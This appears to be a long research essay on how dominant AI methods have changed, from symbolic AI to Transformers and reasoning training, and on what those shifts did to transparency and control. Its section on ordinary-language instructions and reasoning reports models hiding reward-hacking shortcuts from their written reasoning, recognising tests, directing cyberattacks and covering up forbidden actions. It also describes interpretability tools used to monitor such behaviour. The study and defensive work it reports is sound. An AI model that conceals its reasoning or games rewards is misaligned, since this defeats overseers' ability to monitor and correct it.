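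Qu's account fits most of the evidence, including DeepSeek's. The company wrote that its base model had "substantial potential" for complex reasoning and had been trained on a lot of worked mathematics and code, as well as many answers generated by OpenAI's models. But most published experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and far less training than the leading companies can afford. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, or training on tasks in which a model acts over many steps, might let a model do things its base model can't. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study that found this for multi-step tasks.

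### A paradigm shift or an addition?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called reasoning training a "powerful new paradigm" in January 2025. There is a case for the label, because reasoning training gave developers two new things to scale, the compute for reinforcement learning and the compute for each answer. It also changed their everyday work, because they now had to find or create huge numbers of hard questions with checkable answers.

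If a shift is defined as a replacement, however, reasoning training does not count as one, because it was added to existing methods. The network is still usually a Transformer or a close relative, and most of what the model knows still comes from pretraining. The experiments on latent abilities support this view, because they suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior the model already produces at least occasionally, and that behavior must first come from other training. This could change if reinforcement learning came to use most of the compute and taught models most of what they knew.

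Reasoning training was adopted quickly partly because it added to existing language models instead of making them obsolete. A company could apply it to a model it already owned, on chips it already had. Statistical speech recognition took about two decades to displace rules. Of the earlier shifts, only computer vision's switch after AlexNet was comparably quick, taking a year or two, and it made many researchers give up their old methods. The public dates also make the shift to reasoning training look faster than it was, because they leave out OpenAI's unpublished work.

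Dominant methods have absorbed rivals before. Ordinary software took in the rules of expert systems, and hybrid models combine recurrent memory with attention. Each rival survived as part of something else, with some of its original ambition lost. The ambition of reinforcement learning was to learn from experience without imitating people. AlphaZero did so in board games. R1-Zero learned its reasoning habits without human demonstrations, but only after its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and books. Its success is therefore little evidence of whether reinforcement learning could produce a general system by itself. David Silver, AlphaZero's leading researcher, has founded a company on the premise that it could.

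## How much each factor mattered

Merit was the most consistent factor in the shifts since the 1980s, but it often became clear only after hardware improved. In the 1960s, funding probably mattered more. The ratings below are based on the four checks described earlier: whether money came before results, whether rivals were evaluated on a shared test, how methods performed in matched comparisons, and whether a losing method later came back.

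"Strong" means the shift would probably have failed, come many years later or stayed much smaller without the factor. "Moderate" means the factor changed the shift's speed or extent, and "weak" means there is little sign of an effect. Expert systems and the neural networks of 1989–2012 each have two rows, one for the rise and one for the fall.

| Shift | Merit | Funding | Rhetoric | Hardware | Benchmarks | Confidence |
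|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI displaces neural networks, 1960s | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Medium |
| Expert systems rise, to 1986 | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Weak | Medium |
| Expert systems decline, from 1987 | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Medium |
| Statistics replaces rules in speech recognition | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Medium |
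| Neural networks lose ground, 1990s | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Medium |
| Neural networks win, from 2012 | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Moderate | High |
| Transformers replace recurrent networks | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Moderate | High |
| Developers add reasoning training | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Low |

The funding rating for the 1960s is open to dispute, because two of the three main neural network groups abandoned the approach for technical reasons. But those technical problems do not explain why most of the field built on symbolic AI, which ARPA was already funding heavily without any shared test.

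The weak rating for benchmarks in the 1990s is also contested. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers turned to support vector machines because they looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time. But support vector machines had no lead on handwritten digits. Ease of use probably mattered more. It fits none of the five columns, because the definition of merit assumes that every method gets the same expert tuning.

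ImageNet does not get a strong rating for 2012, although it supplied both the training pictures and the audience. Koch and Peterson point to parallel advances on other image datasets and in language processing, so computer vision researchers would probably have adopted neural networks within a few years without it.

The Transformer's merit and its fit with the hardware can be counted as separate advantages, because it showed a large gain over the LSTM in the matched comparison even without the benefit of parallel chips. Confidence is lowest for reasoning training because outsiders don't know what else OpenAI tried.

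### Staying alive, winning and taking over

The ratings combine three effects that are easy to confuse. One factor may keep a method alive while it is losing, another may make it win, and a third may determine how quickly and completely it takes over.

A research approach can survive on little money. The Canadian programme for neural networks had modest funding, and IBM paid for its own speech group. Lotfi and colleagues compare such survival to exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one use later serves another, as when jaw bones became part of the mammalian ear. Neural translation existed by 1997 but only began winning benchmarks in about 2014, after competing with statistical systems that had been tuned for years. The Transformer's attention mechanism also came out of translation research, which had its own conferences and standards. These examples are all ideas that later succeeded,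 so they show that survival is necessary but not how often it leads to success.

Methods usually won because they were better and the available hardware and data were sufficient to show it. The neural networks of 2012 had the same basic design as those of 1989, but researchers could now train them on a million labelled images using cheap parallel chips.

Other factors governed the speed of the takeover. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", which was under 4 percent of the 8,733 papers accepted in 2022. By 2025, 3,720 of 19,800 papers did, or 19 percent. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, grew smoothly.

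The Transformer was already five years old when this surge began, so its merit cannot explain the timing. A more likely trigger is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which showed a wide audience what the method could do. Estimates of the surge's size also depend on how papers are counted. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that over 60 percent of papers at the main language conferences concerned large language models by 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban used a stricter count and found that only about 10 percent of papers at the largest of those conferences had "large language models" as a topic in 2025.

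Long-term funding tends to keep methods alive, merit and hardware tend to make them win, and benchmarks, shared software and company money tend to spread them. This sequence fits neural networks well, speech recognition fairly well, and the other cases less well. In the 1960s, funding affected both which method led and how completely it led, and expert systems spread quickly through promises, without any shared benchmark.

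### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the best-known general theory of these shifts. He argues that methods that make use of growing compute win in the long run. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a more general method overtakes theirs using search (trying many possibilities) or learning.

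Sutton's argument depends on compute getting steadily cheaper. Suppose hand-written knowledge helps as much as ten times more compute. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a rival method without that knowledge catches up in less than seven years. Sutton thinks researchers miss this because they plan as if their computers will stay the same. When a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, the many researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game dismissed it as "brute force".

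Speech recognition broadly supports the theory, though Sutton oversimplifies its history. He says statistical methods won DARPA's competition in the 1970s, but participants still disagree about which of the competing systems were statistical, and the decisive contest came in 1988. The Transformer fits the theory better, since its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Expert systems fit it partly. Their hand-written rules stopped producing gains, but no compute-intensive method replaced them at the time.

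Two cases fit Sutton's theory less well. The perceptron learned from examples and lost to hand-written rules. Sutton could reply that there was not yet enough compute, but he expects it within "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", and for neural networks it took about fifty years. The support vector machine of the 1990s had less knowledge of images built in than the convolutional network, but the convolutional network eventually won. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision systems keep convolution, but treats it as a small exception.

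Being able to use more compute is also not enough to make a method dominant. Evolutionary algorithms could always use more, and they attracted many researchers around 1990, but they did not become dominant. The Bitter Lesson is therefore more useful for ruling out methods that stop improving with scale than for choosing among those that keep improving. To choose, researchers need measured scaling curves like those for the LSTM and the Transformer.

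### Control by funders

Another theory is that funders decided the shifts. It fits the 1960s best, but even then ARPA chose the researchers, who largely chose the method and also influenced the agency's plans. According to Koch and Peterson, the head of ARPA's early computing programme believed in funding "people, not projects". Feigenbaum recalled that 20 or 30 grant holders met for a few days to help the agency plan its next year or two of work. Students of the leading researchers belonged to an "in" group. When the agency needed military justifications for their projects, its own staff wrote them and attached them to the proposals.

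DARPA gained more control with the speech contests of the 1980s because it chose the problem, the competitors and how entries were scored, though it still did not choose the winning method. When funders backed a particular method, the results were often poor, as with DARPA's general expert-system shells and Japan's logic machines.

Large companies mostly invested in deep learning after there was evidence that it worked. Google founded its Brain laboratory in 2011, before AlexNet, but Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 and Google bought DeepMind in 2014, both after AlexNet. Funders have been able to sustain a method, hold it back by withholding money, or help it spread, but they have been much less able to make it work.

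The funders have also changed. According to Koch and Peterson, the American government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. MIT Sloan reports that about 70 percent of people with a PhD in AI now take jobs in industry, up from 20 percent two decades earlier, and that companies build 96 percent of the largest models.

### Has industry narrowed research?

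Companies might narrow a field by concentrating on what they can soon sell. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this on preprints, papers that researchers post online before formal review. An algorithm sorted the papers into topics according to which words appeared together, and the researchers then measured diversity in three ways:

- Balance is high when papers spread evenly over the topics.
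- Weitzman diversity adds up how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each one has.
- Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two. For each pair of topics it multiplies their shares of papers by the distance between them, and then adds up the results.

If a field has two topics, deep learning and logic, and papers divide evenly between them, the product of the shares is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 95 percent of papers are about deep learning, the product is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, so Rao-Stirling diversity falls by about four-fifths. Weitzman diversity does not change, because somebody still works on logic. Weitzman diversity is therefore closer to a measure of which ideas survive, while balance shows how far one idea has taken over.

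Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity generally rose earlier, then also levelled off. AI research therefore became more varied by topic in the first years of deep learning. Methods could still have narrowed into the "monoculture" that Koch and Peterson describe, because one method can spread to many topics. Koch and Peterson count methods, while many of Klinger and colleagues' topics are applications, such as medical scans or advertising.

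To compare companies with everyone else, Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers from each group. Company research was less diverse on all the measures. The difference was less clear when they compared 188 individual organisations. Only five of the 18 versions of that analysis showed a statistically clear difference, though in all five, company research was less diverse. Some of the organisations with the least diverse research were leading universities, including MIT and Stanford.

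Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as others, an average of 26.5 against 13.6, and the gap was about the same after controlling for topic. Companies could therefore steer academics who follow their work, but they may equally be good at spotting promising subjects early. Klinger and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish cause.

Newer studies suggest further narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that computer science papers are becoming more alike as the field gathers around deep learning and generative AI, while the variety of topics in physics and mathematics has not changed. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) suggests that deep learning is overshadowing other AI topics. It also finds that journals give more space than conferences to older subjects such as expert systems.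 Studies that count only conference papers, such as Khanbayov and Kurban's, may therefore exaggerate how far older methods have declined.

Dataset use is concentrated as well. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which datasets researchers used for 133 kinds of task. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median for a task was 0.60. A task with four datasets would have that value if one accounted for 70 percent of uses and the others for 10 percent each. Concentration had increased since 2015, though less clearly in language processing.

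Datasets created by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset uses. In at least half of the computer vision tasks, over 70 percent of the papers that used a dataset took it from another task. One reason, Bernard Koch explained in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), is that researchers may know of a more suitable dataset but use a famous one so that others take the paper seriously.

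A few institutions could influence the whole field through their datasets, since a dataset partly determines which problems researchers treat as important. Koch and colleagues did not test whether this happens. Some of the concentration has an innocent explanation, since large datasets are expensive to make and researchers need common ones to compare results. There is fairly good evidence that AI research has narrowed, but much weaker evidence that companies caused it.

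### Predicted shifts that did not happen

All six cases are famous because something important changed. A factor that seems to explain them may be just as common among methods that had little influence, so failed predictions are a useful check.

Capsule networks, the 2017 design for handling rotated objects, shared several of AlexNet's advantages. Hinton was a co-inventor, and the design addressed a known weakness of existing networks, but it did not displace them. Researchers later sped up a slow step called routing, but *Learning with Capsules* (2022) reports that the step in which capsules vote is also slow on current software and chips. Poor hardware fit is a plausible reason for the failure, but nobody knows whether capsules would have succeeded on better-suited machines.

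Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by passing brief electrical pulses between artificial neurons. Supporters have long hoped they would use far less energy than conventional chips. IBM and Intel have both built them, but they remain niche. *LAND* (2026), a study of ten years of neuromorphic datasets, finds that the typical paper cites only one dataset, which makes it hard to judge from published results how well a design would do on other problems.

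Capsules had a famous advocate and neuromorphic chips had rich sponsors, but both failed, which weakens explanations based on either factor. The failures are more consistent with the high ratings for hardware, because neither idea suited the GPUs on which the winners ran. Two examples cannot settle the matter, particularly because people remember failed predictions mainly when someone prominent made them.

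Khanbayov and Kurban took a more systematic approach, using data from 2017–2021 to set four warning signs that a topic was about to surge, then testing them on 2023–2025. They flagged 63 percent of the topics that did surge. But only 27 percent of the topics they flagged surged, twice the 13.5 percent rate for all topics. Their method also predicts surges in topics, which are far more common than changes in the dominant method.

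### Why nobody can give percentages

The cases cannot show what percentage of a shift each factor explains. Three possible ratings for each of five factors give 243 possible combinations, and the table has only eight rows. The rows are also not independent, because Hinton and LeCun appear in several of them, DARPA paid for work in three, and the contests that began in speech recognition helped create the conditions for ImageNet.

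The larger problem is that the factors interact. Hooker argues that a new method needs many things to go right, and that lacking any one of them can be enough to make it fail. If a network needs both a large dataset and a fast chip, removing either one prevents the success, so we could credit the whole success to either one.

Even in a controlled experiment, the share of an improvement credited to each factor can depend on the order in which the factors are added. When Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network, more data and modern techniques together cut its error rate from 4.1 to 1.25 percent, a drop of 2.85 points. Adding the data first removes 1.4 points, or 49 percent of the total. Adding it after the techniques removes only 0.35 points, or 12 percent. Both figures are correct, and neither order matches what happened historically.

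Having few records of the losing side, as in speech recognition, biases the ratings further. Evidence that the losers lacked money or computers would often be in those records, so without them the table may overstate how much merit mattered.

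## What past shifts did to transparency and control

Researchers judged methods mainly by how well they did a task. They seldom measured how easily a person could explain a system's answers, find out how often it was wrong, or correct its faults. Each shift nonetheless changed these properties, and not always for the worse. Statistical speech recognition, for instance, was harder to explain than hand-written rules but much easier to test.

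### What MYCIN could explain

MYCIN's designers built explanation into the program because they doubted that doctors would follow advice they could not question. When MYCIN asked whether an organism grew in chains, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. Typing HOW listed the rules that had led to a conclusion, such as that the organism was streptococcus. MYCIN drew these explanations from its record of the rules it had applied, so they showed the steps that had produced the answer.

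Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main designer, published a survey of physicians in 1981. The physicians rated a system's ability to explain its advice highest among the demands listed.

The explanations were less useful for learning medicine. William Clancey, who tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules, reported in 1983 that the rules often left out the reasons behind them. One rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but MYCIN could apply the rule without that fact, so nobody had included it, and a student who asked for an explanation got only the rule.

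Good explanations did not get MYCIN into routine hospital use either. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They found MYCIN's acceptable 65 percent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. But consultations were slow, and doctors had to type in the facts of each case.

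A person could also read every rule in an expert system and not notice that one was missing. Koch and Peterson retell an anecdote about a medical program that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had encoded the connection between such diseases and sex. Once somebody spotted the mistake, however, they could fix it by adding one condition. This ease of repair was the great advantage of expert systems, though repairs became harder as the systems grew, as DEC found with XCON.

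### How accuracy displaced other values

The hidden Markov models that beat rules in speech recognition were partly transparent, because an engineer could trace a mistake to the sound probabilities or the word counts. But the probabilities came from thousands of recordings, and changing one by hand to fix a single error could easily cause others. Although engineers lost some control, DARPA gained regular measurements of how often each system failed on new recordings, a kind of measurement MYCIN's designers had never had.

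Accuracy took time to displace other values. Koch and Peterson report that explainable "white box" methods were in fashion in the 1980s and early 1990s. One was the decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of simple questions. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluations as well as test results. Theorists of the time also weighed accuracy against other criteria. Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory required a method to learn from a limited number of examples in a reasonable computing time, and Vapnik's theory favoured simpler models.

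These other standards weakened over time. Tables of accuracy replaced the learning curves that had shown how much data a method needed, and a record score became practically a condition for publishing at the main conferences. In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award at NeurIPS (then called NIPS), compared deep learning to alchemy because so few people understood why it worked. LeCun replied angrily that rejecting methods that work better because their theory is missing was like looking for lost car keys under a street light.

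Some of deep learning's inventors made light of the problem. In his 2020 paper on SwiGLU, a later refinement to the Transformer, Noam Shazeer attributed the success of such designs to "divine benevolence".

Koch and Peterson blame benchmarks for much of this. Benchmark contests gave no credit for explainability, but choosing an explainable method for images or speech did not mean accepting far more errors until after 2012. Contests could also have scored something other than accuracy. Koch and Peterson list safety beside accuracy among the values that formal tests in applied science can put first.

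### DARPA's attempt to add explanations

In 2016 DARPA, which had introduced the accuracy contests, announced a programme called Explainable AI. It ran from 2017 to 2021, after deep learning had become dominant. Some teams designed networks that were easier to interpret. Others left the network unchanged and added a second method to explain it, for example by highlighting the parts of a photograph that most affected its answer.

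The programme's managers reported in a 2021 retrospective that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. The effort of reading an explanation could also make people do worse. Explanations helped most when the system was wrong, and no single technique suited every user and task.

An added explanation has a weakness that MYCIN's did not, because it is a separate calculation and can misrepresent the first one. SHAP, a popular method, divides the credit for an answer among the inputs. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. For a network that computes XOR, with both inputs on, the sums are:

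| Order | Change from input 1 | Change from input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, then input 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Input 2, then input 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

Switching off either input reverses the answer, yet SHAP gives both a score of zero, as if neither mattered. Koch and Peterson note that critics have called SHAP and similar methods misleading, and that the field has made little progress in explaining what a network's weights do. DARPA's programme produced useful tools and a better idea of when people benefit from explanations, but it did not restore what MYCIN had offered.

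### Instructions and reasoning in ordinary language

With language models, a person who can't program can tell the system what to do and object in plain words when it does something else, which hadn't been possible since expert systems. A sentence in the prompt is often enough to correct a language model, whereas correcting an image network meant collecting more examples and training it again.

An instruction to a language model has less force than a rule in an expert system, however. If a programmer deletes a rule, the system can't apply it. An instruction only makes some outputs more likely and others less so. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists cases in which Anthropic's Claude and other models directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

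Models that write out their reasoning also seemed to give people something close to MYCIN's HOW command. Google's researchers designed the Transformer to improve translation and speed up training, not for this purpose. Without the LSTM's memory, a model had to write down any long reasoning, which made the reasoning easier to monitor. People had little use for this until seven years later.

Written reasoning is still not a record of what the model computed. Training can change the text without changing the behaviour behind it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from Google, a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for "reward hacking" to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward by a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without doing its job.

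Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that over the run, words related to hacking became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent at the end.

If actual shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

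| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The number of hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled, yet someone who relied on the reasoning would have seen a small improvement, and someone who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large one.

This was a small run and not part of any released model. But Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. Researchers at OpenAI had seen the same effect in 2025, when they penalised a model on purpose for writing that it intended to cheat. Dragan and Popa say this is why Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

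Even without such a penalty, the text may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test for it did not yet exist.

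### How much understanding researchers have recovered

If the text can mislead, researchers can look inside the network instead. While a model runs, each layer passes on long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, and for years their most ambitious aim was to break a whole network down into understandable parts.

Two of the leading groups have moved away from that aim. Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems in 2025. Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the company needs help now with catching and investigating bad behaviour.

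Translating activations into words has gone better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the model under study:

1. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The other copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close.

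A description that leaves out something important should produce a poor reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the method to look for problems and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, though it had not written this. This matters for testing as well as explanation, since a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. Anthropic has separately described an internal "workspace" in Claude whose contents do not always appear in its output.

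The training does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it. This result is stronger evidence than a plausible description, because the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model.

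By December 2026 Anthropic was monitoring deployed models with systems based on tools of this kind. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Researchers can therefore get useful clues about some of a model's unspoken reasoning, but far less than the full list of steps a doctor could get from MYCIN.

### Did anyone choose a method because it was safer?

The table gives a rough judgement for each shift, comparing the new systems with those they displaced.

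| Shift | Explaining an answer | Testing | Correcting a fault | Did people weigh this when choosing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI displaces neural networks | Easier | Little change | Easier | Little sign of it |
| Expert systems rise | Easier | Little change | Easier, until the rules multiplied | Yes, in medicine |
| Statistics replaces rules in speech | Harder | Much easier | Harder by hand, easier with new data | Testing, yes; explanation, little |
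| Deep learning wins | Harder | Little change | Harder | Some objected and lost |
| Transformers replace recurrent networks | Mixed | Little change | Little change | Little sign of it |
| Developers add reasoning training | Easier in part | Harder | Little change | Partly |

The Transformer's rating is mixed because Koch and Peterson consider it harder to explain than earlier networks, but it has to write out long reasoning, which makes it easier to monitor. Reasoning models have made testing harder, partly because they may detect that they are being tested.

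Safety properties were mostly by-products of these shifts. Readable rules were not the reason ARPA funded symbolic AI in the 1960s, and a loss of interest in explanations was not the reason computer vision researchers adopted AlexNet. Some developers did consider transparency, including MYCIN's designers. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, although this slightly reduced its performance. The company wanted the reasoning to be pleasant for users to read. That motive was commercial, but the change also helps people who monitor the model's reasoning.

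Regulated fields offer better counterexamples. American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. A traditional credit scorecard makes this simple because it adds up points for facts such as late payments, so the lender can list the items that lowered the applicant's score most. The law therefore gave lenders a reason to keep scorecards after more complicated models became available.

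A medical project from the mid-1990s, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, shows the choice even more clearly. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. In 86 percent of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, a neural network assigned the higher risk to the one who died. Logistic regression did so in 77 percent.

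Another program that learned readable rules from the same data had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Sending these patients home because of the rule could have killed them. The researchers could have deleted this rule, but they had no way to know what similar patterns the neural network had learned, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

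The researchers chose the transparent model in that case because a mistake could kill a patient and because someone happened to notice the asthma rule. Transparency did not always require giving up accuracy. By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a model that doctors could inspect and correct, and on the pneumonia data it was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. It drew a separate curve for each risk factor, along with charts for some pairs of factors. The data covered a few dozen facts about each patient that already mean something to a doctor, such as age and blood pressure. The approach helps much less with images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

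## When a successor might come and what would select it

A successor would have to replace large language models, not just add to them as reasoning training did. How often the dominant method changed in the past gives a rough idea of when that might happen, but the estimate depends heavily on which changes one counts.

### What past shifts imply about timing

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. Suppose a method is a years old and today is a random moment in its lifetime. The share of its lifetime that has already passed is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The method will end within t years if that share is larger than a/(a + t), and the chance of this is

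t / (a + t)

The Transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large change within five years is 5/14, or 36 percent. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the chance of a change as large as that one is 5/21, or 24 percent, over the same period. By the same formula, the chance reaches 25 percent after three years for a Transformer-sized change and after about five for one as large as deep learning. Alexander is arguing against the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. Even if AGI does need a new paradigm, that paradigm could arrive soon.

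The formula's only input is an age, so the result depends on which age is used. Reasoning training dates from 2024, and an advance of that size would have a 71 percent chance of arriving within five years. An advance as new as neural networks were in the 1950s would have about a 7 percent chance over the same period. Critics of language models disagree on how far back the field must go. LeCun expects to keep deep learning and drop language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else.

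Another method is to assume that shifts arrive independently at a steady average rate. If n shifts happened in T years, the chance of at least one more in the next five years is 1 − e^(−5n/T).

| Shifts counted | Period | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems, statistical speech recognition, deep learning, Transformer, reasoning training | 1969–2026 | 36% |
| The same without reasoning training | 1969–2026 | 30% |
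| Deep learning, Transformer, reasoning training | 2012–2026 | 66% |
| Transformer, reasoning training | 2013–2026 | 54% |
| Transformer only | 2013–2026 | 32% |

The 66 percent estimate counts shifts from 2012, the year of AlexNet, so the period is certain to contain one. Starting a year later and excluding reasoning training, which replaced nothing, halves the estimate. Three events are also too few to measure a rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate puts the chance of a shift anywhere from 20 to 96 percent.

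These calculations mostly date a shift from the first striking result, but a new method also needs time to take over. Five years passed between the Transformer paper and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, which a future method could do faster because the computers already exist. If the next takeover needs only two years, a method that takes over within five years must be invented within three, and the Lindy estimates fall to 25 and 16 percent. But the invention may already have happened without being widely recognized, just as few people in 2018 knew how important the Transformer would become.

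Alexander expects progress to be faster than the formula predicts, because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI systems may soon add to it. But if most newcomers work on improving language models, as Koch and Peterson's "monoculture" suggests, they contribute less to the search for a replacement. A reasonable starting estimate is a chance of about 30 percent that a change as large as the Transformer happens within five years, though the record would also fit 15 or 60 percent. The chance of a true successor is lower, since a new network design could arrive without replacing language models, as hybrids have.

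### A wager and what counts as a Transformer

In 2022 Jonathan Frankle of Harvard University bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like" model would still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Rush bet against it, partly because S4, a design closer to a recurrent network, was doing well in tests. By October of that year he already expected to lose. He told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that companies must plan very large training runs years ahead, so they will avoid an untried design even if it is better. He also said that chip makers will build hardware to suit Transformers, which makes other designs harder to explore. Rush thought the bet was as much about the "sociology of science" as about language processing.

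Users of the forecasting site Metaculus increasingly agreed with Frankle. A 2024 question on the site is almost the same as the wager, and that October, 13 forecasters gave Transformers a 72 percent chance. The figure rose to 90 percent in 2025 and to 98 percent that autumn, when there were 19 forecasters.

Manifold's play-money market on the Frankle–Rush wager itself, *Is attention all you need?*, stood at only 64 percent in April 2026. The traders may have been less careful, but the terms are also vague. One trader asked whether hybrids count. Another, who had spoken to Rush, reported that a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, counts as a Transformer if the sub-networks are Transformers. Rush told Potts it was unclear whether a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it in steps, would count if it consisted mostly of attention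 layers.

Other forecasting questions differ on whether a hybrid counts as a new architecture. Under the rules of one Manifold market on whether Transformers will lose their dominance, hybrids do not count as a loss. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* accepts both diffusion language models and a "significant fusion" with other components, provided the result is much better in some important way. It stood at 46 percent in August 2025, with only three traders. A hybrid such as Kimi K3 could qualify as a new architecture in this market while still counting as a Transformer in the first.

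The wager would be a poor test of whether a successor has arrived, even with a clear definition. It concerns the network's design, so Frankle would win if a completely new training method took over but still used Transformers. Rush would win if a recurrent network replaced attention, even if developers trained it on the same text and sold it as the same chatbot. The wager also covers only language benchmarks, so a method that succeeded first in robotics would not affect it.

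### What researchers and executives expect

In a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), 76 percent of survey respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey included 475 people, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

The survey question covered all current approaches, although people often cite the result as a verdict on language models, as The Decoder's headline does. The study ended in spring 2025, before a language model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The answers also don't show when a successor might come, because a method that falls short of AGI can stay dominant for decades if nobody finds anything better.

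The publication Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and now chairman of Google DeepMind, gave a roughly 50 percent chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. In October 2026 he predicted AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). If he still holds the first view, he must expect researchers to find any missing ideas within that time. A missing idea could be an addition, like reasoning training, rather than a successor. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach) quotes a bolder bet from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that researchers can still find an architecture that would be as big a gain as the Transformer was over the LSTM. Both men lead or have led companies that benefit from the expectation of rapid progress.

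### Who is paying for alternatives

Several well-known researchers have left large companies to work on other methods. Most of the money has gone to world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes, often in response to an action. The table combines figures from Transformer and Dina (2026), *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*.

| Company | Approach | Money raised in 2026 | Reported valuation |
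|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Reinforcement learning without human data | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
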